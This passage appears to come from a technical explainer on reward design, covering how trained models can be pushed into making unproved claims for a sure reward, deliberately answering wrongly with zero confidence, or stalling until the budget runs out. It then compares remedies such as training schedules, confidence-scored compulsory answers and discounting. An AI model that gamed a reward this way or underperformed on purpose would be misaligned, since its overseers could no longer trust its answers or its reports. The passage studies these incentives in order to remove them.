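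One way to prevent a collapse is to let the model improve before increasing what it loses by failing. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this on a logic task where the model could make an unproved claim for a sure reward or attempt a proof that might fail. When they first rewarded only valid proofs and then switched to less favourable terms, the model gave the honest verdict on 78% to 82% of the problems where the unproved claim was false. When they trained it on those terms from the start, it did so on 20% to 47%. They did not try this schedule with abstention.

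Che and colleagues instead remove abstention from training. The model must answer every question and report a confidence c between 0 and 1, and the designer decides later which answers to withhold. With Y equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the score is

score = αY + 1 − (Y − c)²

The weight α must be above 1. With α = 0, a model with a 30% chance of success that reports 0.3 scores 0.79 on average, while one that answers wrongly on purpose and reports 0 scores 1. With α = 2, the weight they used, the honest attempt scores 1.39 on average and the deliberate failure still scores 1.

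This design also removes the reason to run out of budget, as long as an unfinished attempt scores 0, because a wrong answer with a confidence of 0 scores more than that. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the share of questions on which it was confident enough to answer rose from 47% to about 80%. The confidence came from a separate readout of the model's internal state, so the result may not hold for confidence stated in words. The method also doesn't suit a robot whose failed attempts do damage, because the robot has to make every attempt.

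The table compares the remedies when acting has a negative expected value.

| Remedy | Effect on postponing | Effect on escaping | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise γ towards 1 | Shrinks the gain, to zero at γ = 1 | Little or none | Noisier, slower learning |
| Average reward | Ignores a single finite delay, but can favour delaying repeated attempts | None if waiting is free | Cannot choose when to act once |
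| Average reward, then bias | Removes the gain from a single delay | None if waiting is free | Needs specialised algorithms |
| Blackwell optimality | Favours delay only to break ties on bias | None if waiting is free | Needs specialised algorithms |
| Potential-based shaping, zero at the end | None | None | Changes how learning proceeds |
| Reward for stopping, above the return from stalling | Removes it | Removes it | Agent may give up on solvable tasks |
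| Compulsory answer with a confidence report | Removes it if unfinished attempts score lowest | Removes it if unfinished attempts score lowest | Every attempt must go ahead, however risky |
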